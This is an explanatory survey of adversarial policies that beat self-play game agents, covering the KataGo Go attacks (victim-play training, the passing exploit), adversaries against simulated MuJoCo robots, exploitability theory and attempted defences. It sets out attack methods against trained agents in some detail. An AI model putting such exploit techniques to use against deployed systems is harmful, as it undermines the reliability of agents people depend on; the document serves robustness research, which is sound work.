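# Weak opponents that beat superhuman game agents, and what the defeats show about those agents

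## Self-play agents, exploitability and the question at issue

Several computer programs have learned to beat the best humans at board games by playing against themselves. Some of them still lose to opponents that play badly. The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which was running at settings well above human strength. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, then beat that opponent by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The opponent also played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server, where it was ranked about 17 kyu, roughly the level of a novice.

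A novice beats the opponent, the opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals. The last of these claims rests partly on an estimate. Wang and colleagues put KataGo's rating near 4,500 when it examines 512 positions per move, on a scale where the top human was rated 3,845. They start from ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and link it to KataGo through matches between programs. This method assumes that whoever beats the better player also beats the worse one, and the novice-level opponent violates that assumption. The estimate is still a fair guide to ordinary games, which even the best humans almost never win against such programs, but it doesn't predict how KataGo will do against an opponent built specifically to beat it.

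### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty point of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. *The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) sets out the version of the rules that computer programs commonly use in ten short statements. This version also forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. This "superko" rule stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stone for ever.

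A group with two enclosed empty points, called eyes, is alive, which means the opponent can never capture it unless its owner fills an eye by mistake. For example, suppose Black has a group in the bottom left corner with stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1, where columns are lettered from the left and rows are numbered from the bottom. White has surrounded the group with stones that are themselves safe, so Black's only liberties are A1 and C1. White must fill both to capture the group, but can fill only one at a time. A white stone on A1 would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because C1 is still open. It would be removed immediately, restoring the previous position, which superko forbids. The same is true of a white stone on C1.

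Without the black stone on B1, the points A1, B1 and C1 form one space, and the group's survival depends on whose turn it is. Black can play B1 to make two eyes again. If White plays there first, Black can no longer divide the space, and White can keep playing inside it until it captures the whole group. The group is therefore dead once White plays B1, even though it is still on the board with two liberties.

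The rules define liberties and captures exactly, but "alive" and "dead" describe what would happen to a group if both sides played well. A group usually lives by making two eyes. A group without them can sometimes survive by connecting to a living group, or by capturing some of the surrounding stones before its own liberties run out, so judging its status can mean counting liberties on both sides.

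Two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point enclosed only by their stones, and White gets a few extra points for having moved second. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring, whereas under Tromp's basic rules the board is scored without removing any stones. Under either method, the capture of one large group can decide the game. A player who has 40 stones captured loses 40 points and the opponent gains about 40, a swing of about 80 in a game that strong players often win by only a few points.

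### How an AlphaZero-style agent trains and plays

KataGo uses a method that DeepMind introduced with AlphaGo Zero and generalised to other games in AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a single neural network that takes a board position as input. Its policy head gives each possible move a probability, and its value head estimates the chance that the player whose turn it is will win.

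The network can play without search by choosing moves from the policy head, and KataGo in that mode is about as strong as a weak professional. Normally the program adds a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a sequence of moves, favouring those that the policy head rates highly and those that have led to good values so far, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages along the path. Each pass is called a playout, and the number of positions the program tries per move is its visit count. After the last playout, it usually plays the move with the most visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than the best humans above about 128 playouts per move.

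Training uses the same machinery. The program plays games against itself with search switched on, and for each sampled position it stores two facts: how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who went on to win. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that describes KataGo, gives the quantity that training minimises. It scores each prediction by its cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which for a given target $p$ is smallest when the prediction $q$ equals it:

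$$L = 1.5\,H(z,\hat z) + H(\pi,\hat\pi) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result and $\hat z$ is the value head's prediction of it; $\pi$ is the search's distribution over moves and $\hat\pi$ is the policy head's. The last term, with a very small constant $\lambda$, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, and the factor 1.5 makes the result count somewhat more than the moves. The policy head therefore learns to predict the search's distribution over moves, and the value head learns to predict who wins. A better network improves the search, which produces better targets for the next network. DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength to this loop, which needs no human games to start from. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

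Neither target labels groups or eyes, so the network learns about life and death only because this helps it predict results and moves. KataGo gets more help than AlphaZero because Wu added further outputs, including one that predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Wu reasoned that a network trained only on wins and losses has to infer which part of the board decided the game, while an ownership target shows it where its prediction went wrong. The points under a dead group normally end up with the opponent, so the ownership target comes close to teaching life and death directly. This makes KataGo's blunders harder to blame on coarse feedback, though the feedback covers only positions that occur in self-play.

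The other agents in this literature are much simpler. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks or try to run past a blocker. Each robot's network receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, then outputs the next movement without any search. These agents also learned by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. When such a robot loses to an opponent that never stands up, the mistake comes from the trained network alone. KataGo's losses need more explanation because they persist even when it searches extensively.

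### Adversaries, victims and exploitability

Gleave and colleagues call a player trained to beat one particular opponent an adversarial policy, and the opponent the victim. The adversary can influence what the victim observes only by making moves in the game that any player could make. The victim does not learn during the attack. This makes the adversary's task manageable, because a victim with fixed behaviour becomes part of the environment, and the two-player game becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. In the Go attack, the adversary could also run the victim's network on any position but could not inspect its weights.

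Game theory has a measure of how much such an opponent could gain. Write $u(a,b)$ for the average result of agent $a$ against agent $b$, with a win worth $+1$ and a loss $-1$, and let the agents swap colours so that neither has an edge. The exploitability of $b$ is

$$\mathrm{expl}(b) = \max_a u(a,b) - v^*$$

where $v^*$ is the result that perfect play guarantees against a perfect opponent, which is 0 once the colours alternate. An adversary that wins 97 per cent of its games scores $0.97 - 0.03 = 0.94$, so its victim has an exploitability of at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. This is only a lower bound, because a better adversary might exist. Nobody can compute the exact figure for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions.

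A high win rate against KataGo does not by itself show that an adversary has found a specific flaw. Go is too complex for any feasible program to play perfectly, so every program has weak spots. A perfect player would presumably beat KataGo every time, and a version of KataGo trained for longer might too. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack, so they look for two further signs. The first is that the adversary needs far less computation than KataGo; their strongest used about 14 per cent of the computation that went into training KataGo. The second is non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. If an adversary beats KataGo but loses to players that KataGo beats, it has not become good at Go. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as non-transitive if it contains agents with $u(a,b) > 0$ and $u(b,c) >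 0$ but $u(a,c) \le 0$.

### Why self-play looked sufficient

There were good reasons to expect a self-play agent to be hard to exploit. It trains against an opponent that is as strong as itself and profits from every mistake, so training should expose any easily found exploit early and remove it. Theory supports the same expectation. Suppose self-play settles on an agent $b$ that is a best response to itself, meaning that no agent does better against $b$ than $b$ does. An agent scores 0 against its own copy, so $\max_a u(a,b) = u(b,b) = 0$, and the exploitability of $b$ is zero. Such an agent is a Nash equilibrium, and in this setting it beats or ties everyone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, which include Go. In games with hidden information, it can cycle instead.

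Training each new agent to beat the previous one can go in circles, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If the first agent always plays rock, the best reply always plays paper, the best reply to that always plays scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock again. Every new agent beats the one before it, but the sequence never improves. The unexploitable strategy, which plays each option with probability one third, never appears in it.

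Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, state the assumption behind self-play, which is that the game is transitive. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating $f$ such that agent $a$'s payoff against agent $b$ is $u(a,b) = f(a) - f(b)$. An agent that improves against one opponent, such as its own earlier version, therefore improves against all of them. In a purely cyclic game, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Training against the latest version of oneself works on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part the agent can keep changing strategy without getting better overall.

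KataGo's training builds in this assumption directly. In Wu's main run, a new network replaced the current one if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. That test could not show whether the new network had become worse against some third kind of player. Weak opponents would not have seemed worth including either. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that under the Elo model, which chess and Go players use for ratings, a much weaker opponent gives a learner almost no signal because the learner already wins nearly every game. They also warn that an agent that appears to be dominated may belong to a cycle nobody has observed yet, as a bad Go player that beats KataGo does.

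The convergence proof does not carry over to the practical program, because it assumes an idealised learner whose corrections eventually reach every situation that matters. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. At a few hundred moves each, those games contain on the order of $10^{10}$ positions, out of $10^{172}$ possible ones. The network has to generalise to the rest, and training does not correct its errors in positions that strong players have no reason to enter. A weak player, or one that imitates weakness, can steer the game into those positions deliberately.

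One might still hope that this matters less as agents get stronger. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy have few cycles among the very worst strategies, enormous numbers in the middle, and few again near perfect play. It also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, players use early moves on one half of the board to send each other 1,000 bits of information while either side can still win. This allows for $2^{1000}$ strategies that announce their identity in code and then act out whatever result a prearranged table assigns to the pair, and the table can make the wins run in a circle. Nobody who was trying to win would play like this, and the paper places such strategies well below the top.

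The evidence for the narrow top is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues found the shape in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in human games from two online chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023), which used more than 10,000 Chinese chess game records, found the most cycles among players who won between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and fewer among those who won more or less often. But the people in these records were trying to beat whoever they faced. None of them had spent a million games learning only to beat one fixed player, so we can learn little from these records about how many such specialists exist.

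Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that play at KataGo's level is mostly transitive. The conflict is sharpest in the simplified model that Czarnecki and colleagues use for their theorems, where strategies fall into layers, each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below, and cycles stay within a layer. The novice, the adversary and KataGo form a cycle, so the model has to put all three in the same layer. This grouping makes no sense as a ranking of skill at ordinary Go, but it reasonably describes how far each of them is from perfect play. The spinning top narrows towards the equilibrium, and a program can be far stronger than any human without being near it. Czarnecki and colleagues allowed for something like this, and warned that training can find highly exploitable strategies and that learning algorithms may suffer more from cycles than humans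 do.

### Concept or stand-in, picture or pursuit

None of this theory explains why KataGo fails where it does, or what the failure shows about the agent.

The first question is whether the agent has the concept that a position calls for or a substitute that usually agrees with it. In Go, for example, a group of any shape is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against good defence. A network might instead rate a group as safe when it is large, has friendly stones nearby and shows no sign of weakness in any one area. In games between strong players, this rule might give the right answer nearly every time. The training loss compares predictions with results only on positions from self-play, so it cannot favour the concept or the rule where the two agree. A network that used the rule would have shallow competence, meaning that it would succeed by relying on regularities of ordinary play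 and fail when an opponent removed them.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show that an agent lacks a concept, since strong human players who know what a liberty is still miscount liberties. Errors would be stronger evidence if they clustered around a feature that makes no difference under the rules, in positions where a much weaker player finds the answer at once. KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones may fit this pattern. The difference between having a concept and relying on a substitute may also be one of degree, since a substitute becomes hard to distinguish from the concept after enough corrections.

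The second question is whether the agent fails because it misjudges the position or because it pursues something other than winning. A player who gives away a large group may have thought it was safe, or may have seen the danger and had another goal, and the moves can look the same in both cases. With KataGo one can check, at least in part, because its value head estimates the chance of winning at every turn. If that estimate stays high while the group is dying, the program has misjudged the position and is choosing moves that would be sensible if its judgment were right. The project website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the victim's estimated chance of winning stays high even many moves after its loss has become irreversible. The simulated robots' policies output movements but no such estimate, so when a runner falls over in front of an opponent that is lying on the ground, researchers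 need another way to tell what went wrong.

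## Opponents trained to beat simulated robots

The simulated robots, which came before the Go programs, play four two-player games. Bansal and colleagues built the games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and OpenAI released trained players for them in 2018. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, a kicker shoots at a goal and a goalkeeper tries to block the shot. Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round arena, where a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

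Long self-play had made these players the best available for their games, but they were not superhuman. Some were clumsy enough to lose as many as 30 to 50 per cent of penalties to goalkeepers that moved at random or exerted no force. Their defeats are interesting because of how the winners played.

### The attack and its results

Gleave and colleagues held each victim fixed, which left the attacker with a one-player problem. If $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the next state of the game when the adversary does $a_\alpha$ and the victim does $a_\nu$ in state $s$, the dynamics of that problem are

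$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy. They solved it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes towards actions that turned out better than expected. The reward came only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw, so nothing in it asked the adversary to confuse anyone. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of what the victims had received, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim they trained five adversaries from different random starts and kept the best.

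In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and stays there, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary wins 86 per cent of games, while the blocker that had trained alongside the runner wins 47 per cent. This shows that self-play had not reached an equilibrium, because in equilibrium no blocker could beat this runner more than 47 per cent of the time.

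The sumo results are weaker. Lying down loses at once in Sumo Humans, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary opponents did. It did poorly in Sumo Ants.

The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) repeated the same attack, which won 56 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, against 38 for the normal blocker. In Sumo Humans it won only 22 per cent, though it won or drew 61. A difference in rules probably explains part of that gap. Bansal and colleagues counted a fall before any contact as a draw, and Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss so that attacks without contact could succeed. In Sumo Ants the attack won 10 per cent, against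 39 for the ordinary opponent. Bui and colleagues then built a stronger attack, in which a second network learns to predict the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. It won 89 per cent in Kick and Defend and 72 per cent in Sumo Humans, but only 3 per cent in Sumo Ants, where it mostly played for draws.

### Blinding the runner

A blocker on the ground might still win by getting in the runner's way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They did not change the runner's weights or the adversary.

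| Games won by | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A masked runner, which cannot see its opponent, does worse than a normal runner against a normal blocker. Against the adversary, the normal runner nearly always loses, while the masked runner wins 99 per cent of the time. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes. The four players also form a cycle, in which the normal blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, and the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker.

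Masking the runner's view of the adversary helps show whether a losing agent has misread its situation or is pursuing something other than winning. Gleave and colleagues do not report an ongoing estimate of the runner's chances, like that from KataGo's value head. But the masked runner has the same weights, and it crosses the line almost every time when it cannot see the adversary. Its ability and disposition to run to the line are intact, and the trouble lies in how it responds to one part of its input.

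Bui and colleagues tried the reverse and blinded the blockers. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38 per cent to 1 per cent, because it needs to see the runner to block it. The win rate of the adversary trained by the original method fell only from 56 per cent to 48 per cent, because most of its success comes from a routine that it can perform without seeing the runner.

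### Good's theorem

It seems odd that an agent could do better with less information. Gleave and colleagues contrast their victims with an ideal Bayesian agent, for which free information never has negative value. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose an agent gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $Cr(h)$ and must choose an act $a$ that pays $a(h)$ if $h$ is true. Before choosing, it can learn for free which one of several possible observations $p$ is true. In the notation that Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, use for the proof, Good's result is

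$$\sum_{p}\max_{a}\sum_{h} Cr(h \wedge p)\,a(h) \;\ge\; \max_{a}\sum_{h} Cr(h)\,a(h).$$

The right-hand side is the expected payoff of choosing the best single act without looking. The left-hand side is the expected payoff of looking first and then choosing the best act given what is seen. An agent that looks can always ignore what it sees and take the act it would have chosen without looking, which gives exactly the right-hand side. Any observation that makes a different act better can only increase this payoff.

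The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its probabilities by conditioning on what it observes, and knows in advance that it will do so. It also assumes that looking does not change the facts that success depends on. The benefit is only an expected benefit, calculated from the agent's own probabilities before it looks. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a racing tip, which may be worth hearing on average but still mislead on a particular day.

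Because of that last condition, the masking result does not strictly contradict the theorem. The runner learned to use its view of opponents in games against normal blockers, and against them the view helps: it cuts the runner's losses from 78 per cent to 47. Suppose now that a fraction $q$ of its opponents are adversaries and the rest are normal. Seeing reduces its losses overall as long as

$$0.47(1-q) + 0.86q < 0.78(1-q) + 0.01q,$$

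which holds for $q$ below about 0.27. A runner that expected to meet adversaries less often than that would be right to look, even though looking loses it nearly every game against an adversary.

The result shows that the runner falls well short of what an ideal agent could do with the same information. An ideal agent that assigned any real probability to blockers lying on the ground would recognise that this one was lying there and run past it. The actual runner could have won by running as it does when masked, but it did not. Perhaps self-play provided no evidence that it would meet such opponents, or perhaps it failed to apply what it had learned; the masking test cannot show which explanation is right. Masking is not a defence either, because the adversary had trained against a runner that could see, and the masked runner already loses most of its games to an ordinary blocker.

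### A missing concept or unfamiliar inputs

One interpretation is that the runner's competence is shallow. It learned to get past opponents that stand and block, but not the more general fact that an opponent on the ground poses little threat. Another is that a small network received inputs unlike those in its training, and its outputs went wrong for reasons that have little to do with the game.

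The controls in Gleave and colleagues' experiments count against the first reading, at least in its simple form. They also tested the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force, and so could not hold itself up. Both opponents won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. If the runner lost because it had not learned that a collapsed opponent is harmless, it should also have lost to the opponent that exerted no force.

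The same controls rule out a crude version of the second reading, in which any strange opponent would beat the victim. The adversary had to search for particular strange behaviour. Measurements inside the victim's network support this. Gleave and colleagues recorded the outputs of its two hidden layers, each with 64 units, over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the recordings from games against one normal opponent, then calculated how probable the recordings from other games were under that model. Recordings from games against the adversary were the least probable, but those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more probable, even though the adversary usually wins in You Shall Not Pass and the random opponent almost never does. In Sumo Humans, even some normal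 opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent did. Unusual activations therefore accompany the attack but are not enough to explain the losses.

Gleave and colleagues suggested that the attack works better when the opponent controls more of the victim's inputs, because the opponent then has more combinations to search. Their evidence was that the attack worked better in Sumo Humans, where the opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the victim's inputs, than in Sumo Ants, where they make up 15. This comparison is weak, since a four-legged body differs from a humanoid in much more than its number of joints.

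Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a cleaner test of whether a large number of inputs helps an attacker. In their game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out by watching. The attack failed in the original game. They then added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 tokens, and trained new victims with it. The tokens affected neither movement nor score, and the best policy would ignore them. The attack succeeded against the new victims, but failed when the channel had fewer than 25 tokens. They also found adversaries in Laser Tag, a simple grid game, without adding anything, so a large number of inputs seems to be helpful to an attacker but not necessary.

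The best evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause these defeats comes from an even simpler task. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) describes a robot trained to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the far side of a road that neither could cross. The robot observed only twelve numbers, and the human's position had no bearing on the task. Its network had two hidden layers of 64 units, the same size as the layers that Gleave and colleagues recorded. Robots trained beside a human who took random steps scored close to the maximum of 6. Lim and Soh then trained simulated humans to lower the robots' scores, and average scores fell by as much as 126 per cent. Scores could drop below zero because the robot lost points for every wasted step. Typically, the human stayed near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving.

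A human taking random steps rarely strays far, so the robots had seldom seen one near the edge. Lim and Soh trained new robots beside a human who kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, which covered more ground. Against adversarial humans, these robots never averaged less than 5.27. Their input-layer weights on the human's position stayed well above zero, so they had not learned to disregard the human at that layer. Seeing more positions in training was apparently enough to make them more robust. However, Lim and Soh don't specify whether they trained fresh adversaries against the new robots, and without that step a defence can look much better than it is.

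For the robots, the evidence favours unfamiliar inputs as the explanation, although the adversary must search for the harmful ones. No one has found a feature of the game that the runner consistently gets wrong. Whether the network's small size matters is still a guess, because none of these experiments varied the size of the network. The two explanations also overlap, since a policy that works only for opponent positions seen in training is relying on a very low-level regularity of ordinary play. Wang and colleagues make a similar conjecture about one of their attacks on KataGo, which plays Go, where it is easier to say what concept might be missing.

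### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner against its adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10. This is consistent with the runner having lost because it had never met such an opponent. But the fine-tuned runner also forgot how to play against a normal blocker. When they trained it against both opponents, it kept most of its old skill, though the normal blocker now won 57 per cent of games, up from 48.

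They then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also lie on the ground, but they win by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because confusing the runner no longer seemed to work and the adversary had to make contact. Tripping over an opponent is a more ordinary failure than falling without being touched. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it had this weakness from the start, although the first adversary won without exploiting it.

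Retraining need not make a robot worse at its normal game. Bui and colleagues retrained the runner against a mixture of their stronger adversary and the normal blocker, and its win rate against the normal blocker rose from 62 to 72 per cent. It also won 88 per cent of games against the stronger adversary, but it had practised against that opponent, so the result is weak evidence of how it would fare against a new one.

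Czempin and Gleave trained victims in Laser Tag against populations of up to 80 opponents, hoping that variety would cover strategies that self-play misses. New adversaries still eventually got ahead of a victim trained against the largest population, though they needed almost twice as much training as they did against a self-play victim. The defence also required training 80 opponents for as long as the victim. In Simple Push, two opponents were enough to hold off an adversary with as much training as the victim, perhaps because that game has only a few distinct strategies. Attempts to defend Go programs had similar difficulty with new attacks.

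### Humanoid robots since 2025

Simulated humanoids have become much more capable, and some of their controllers now run on real robots. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Unitree G1 robots, which have 29 joints, to box each other. The policy chooses among movements learned from recordings of professional boxers, and a second network turns each choice into joint positions. In simple self-play, where each agent trains against its latest opponent, strategies cycled, as theory predicts can happen. A method that also learns an average of the agent's past strategies produced a boxer that won 76 per cent of bouts against the one from simple self-play. A bout ends when anything but a foot touches the ground, so an opponent that lay down would lose immediately, although an adversary might find some other posture that works, as in sumo.

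These win rates come from matches between agents trained with different methods, and Yin and colleagues do not report training an adversary against the finished boxer. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), which covers humanoid boxing and ant sumo, tests its final policy against itself and its earlier versions. Neither kind of test can show that the new robots are safe from this attack, because the runner in You Shall Not Pass also performed well against its training partner.

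Work on robust control does use trained attackers, but they are not physical opponents. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained one to distort a G1's sensor readings and motor commands. It was penalized for each intervention, so it learned to intervene when the robot was vulnerable. The researchers argue that a constant attack would mostly teach the robot to move cautiously. Alternating between training the attacker and training the robot made the real robot steadier on difficult terrain and in fast whole-body movements. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports good performance under four kinds of attack for a simulated humanoid with 348 inputs. These results are consistent with the view that wider training coverage makes such controllers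 less fragile. But an attacker that rewrites sensor readings differs from an opponent that can influence them only by moving its own body, and robustness to one may not carry over to the other.

Researchers have since developed more sophisticated ways to train such opponents. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write and revise a reward function for each victim. In Sumo Humans, the function rewards winning, but also penalizes tilting and gives bonuses for unbalancing the other player. The method then trains the adversary further on states where a poor action harms the victim most, and the paper reports higher success rates than earlier methods. Researchers also still run tests on the robots from 2018, for example in *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in trained agents. None of this work trains an opponent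 against one of the new humanoid boxers, which would be the most direct test of whether the runner's weakness was specific to small networks of its time.

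## Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo with the same basic method that had worked on the robots. They kept KataGo fixed and trained another player to beat it. This was harder in Go because KataGo looks ahead before it moves, so a trap has to work despite that search. A new player also loses essentially every game against KataGo, so it has almost no wins to learn from.

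### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary is an AlphaZero-style agent built on KataGo's training code, but it plays its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learns only from positions where it is its own turn to move. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would learn to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play.

They also changed the search. When it is the searching player's own turn in position $x$, the search follows the move that leads to the position $c$ with the highest value of

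$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined beyond $c$ so far, $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $S$ is the number of positions examined below a point in the tree, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head gives a high probability but the search has rarely examined.

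An ordinary search applies the same rule with the signs reversed when it is the opponent's turn. It assumes that the opponent will look for the reply that hurts the searching player most, as a copy of itself would. The adversary's search drops this assumption and draws the opponent's move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's own policy head gives:

$$c \sim \pi^{v}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Suppose a move sets a trap, and KataGo's policy head gives a 90% probability to replies that fall into it. An ordinary search soon finds the reply that avoids the trap, concentrates on it, and gives the move a low value. The adversary's search samples KataGo's replies from the policy head, so it follows that reply only one time in ten and the move keeps a high value. The attacker therefore needs to be able to query KataGo's network.

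Sampling moves from KataGo's policy head models KataGo without search almost exactly, but it underestimates KataGo with search, which sometimes finds a defence that the policy head misses. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns. This version predicts KataGo's moves much better, but it multiplies the computation for every move by KataGo's visit count, so they trained with the policy-head version.

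The adversary starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the rule against reading them, and Wang and colleagues thought a random start would encourage a search for KataGo's weaknesses instead of producing a slightly stronger ordinary player. Early on, the adversary can learn even from games it loses, because it also trains on the additional targets used to train KataGo, such as which player owns each point at the end of the game.

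The researchers arranged the victims in order of strength so that the adversary could win some games. The KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to the next once it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of the two training runs, it worked through 11 networks. It then faced the strongest one with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072, and had to win 75 per cent of games before each increase.

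The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation. The adversary searched 600 positions per move.

### The passing attack

The first adversary learned to end the game early. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves some weak stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the scoring rules in use, the adversary gets the points in its corner, while the empty points around its scattered stones count for neither player because they touch both colours.

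Against KataGo without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took 0.13 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the 3 in which it did not pass. After its last move on the board, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent in every game. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

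The adversary won 98.8 per cent of the time, and its own network had predicted 98.6 per cent, so a network with far fewer layers than KataGo's can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges them because games against the adversary look very different from KataGo's training games.

Much cruder opponents could exploit the same weakness. One script played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win. It won every game against a KataGo network taken from about a quarter of the way through training and playing without search. Another script, which played random moves around the edge of the board, won 45 per cent of its games as White against the strongest network. The runner in You Shall Not Pass almost never lost to a random opponent, so in this respect KataGo's policy head was more fragile than the runner. The scripts stopped working well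 once KataGo searched with 4 visits per move.

Even the trained adversary succeeded only when KataGo searched very little. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 15 per cent of games, or 88 per cent if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits it won only 8 per cent even with exact simulation, and from 32 visits the attack failed. When KataGo's search tries the adversary's pass as a reply, it reaches the end of the game and gets the true score instead of relying on the value head's estimate.

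### A dispute about the rules

Many Go players thought this result proved nothing. Two people who reached the final position would agree that the adversary's scattered stones were dead, remove them, and declare KataGo the winner by a wide margin. These players thought KataGo had played correctly and lost only because of how a program scored the game. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, KataGo's high estimate is right in a sense, because it could easily capture most of the adversary's scattered stones. Some critics added that Wu had designed KataGo for human users, so it had good reason to pass when a human would.

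Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Those rules are Tromp's, except that before scoring, the program removes stones that lie inside territory surrounded by "pass-alive" groups. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed on every turn. KataGo's groups in the games it lost were not pass-alive, so the adversary's stones stayed on the board.

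KataGo trained under a mixture of rules and receives the current rules as an input. Wu estimated that this exact version of the rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent if versions with differences irrelevant to the attack are included. No other version was more common. Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's optional settings that make it pass sooner for the convenience of human opponents.

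In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), Gleave, McLean and colleagues add that KataGo has no built-in information about how humans play. They think it is largely luck that the weakness does not matter under human rules.

The reply is right that KataGo's early pass is a mistake by its own standard, since KataGo had the rules as an input and stops passing in these positions when it searches with just 32 visits per move. But training under a rule doesn't guarantee much practice with positions in which the rule decides the game. Two strong players will rarely both pass while such stones remain and the result depends on them. The critics are also right that the mistake is weak evidence about KataGo's understanding of groups and captures, because it concerns when to stop playing.

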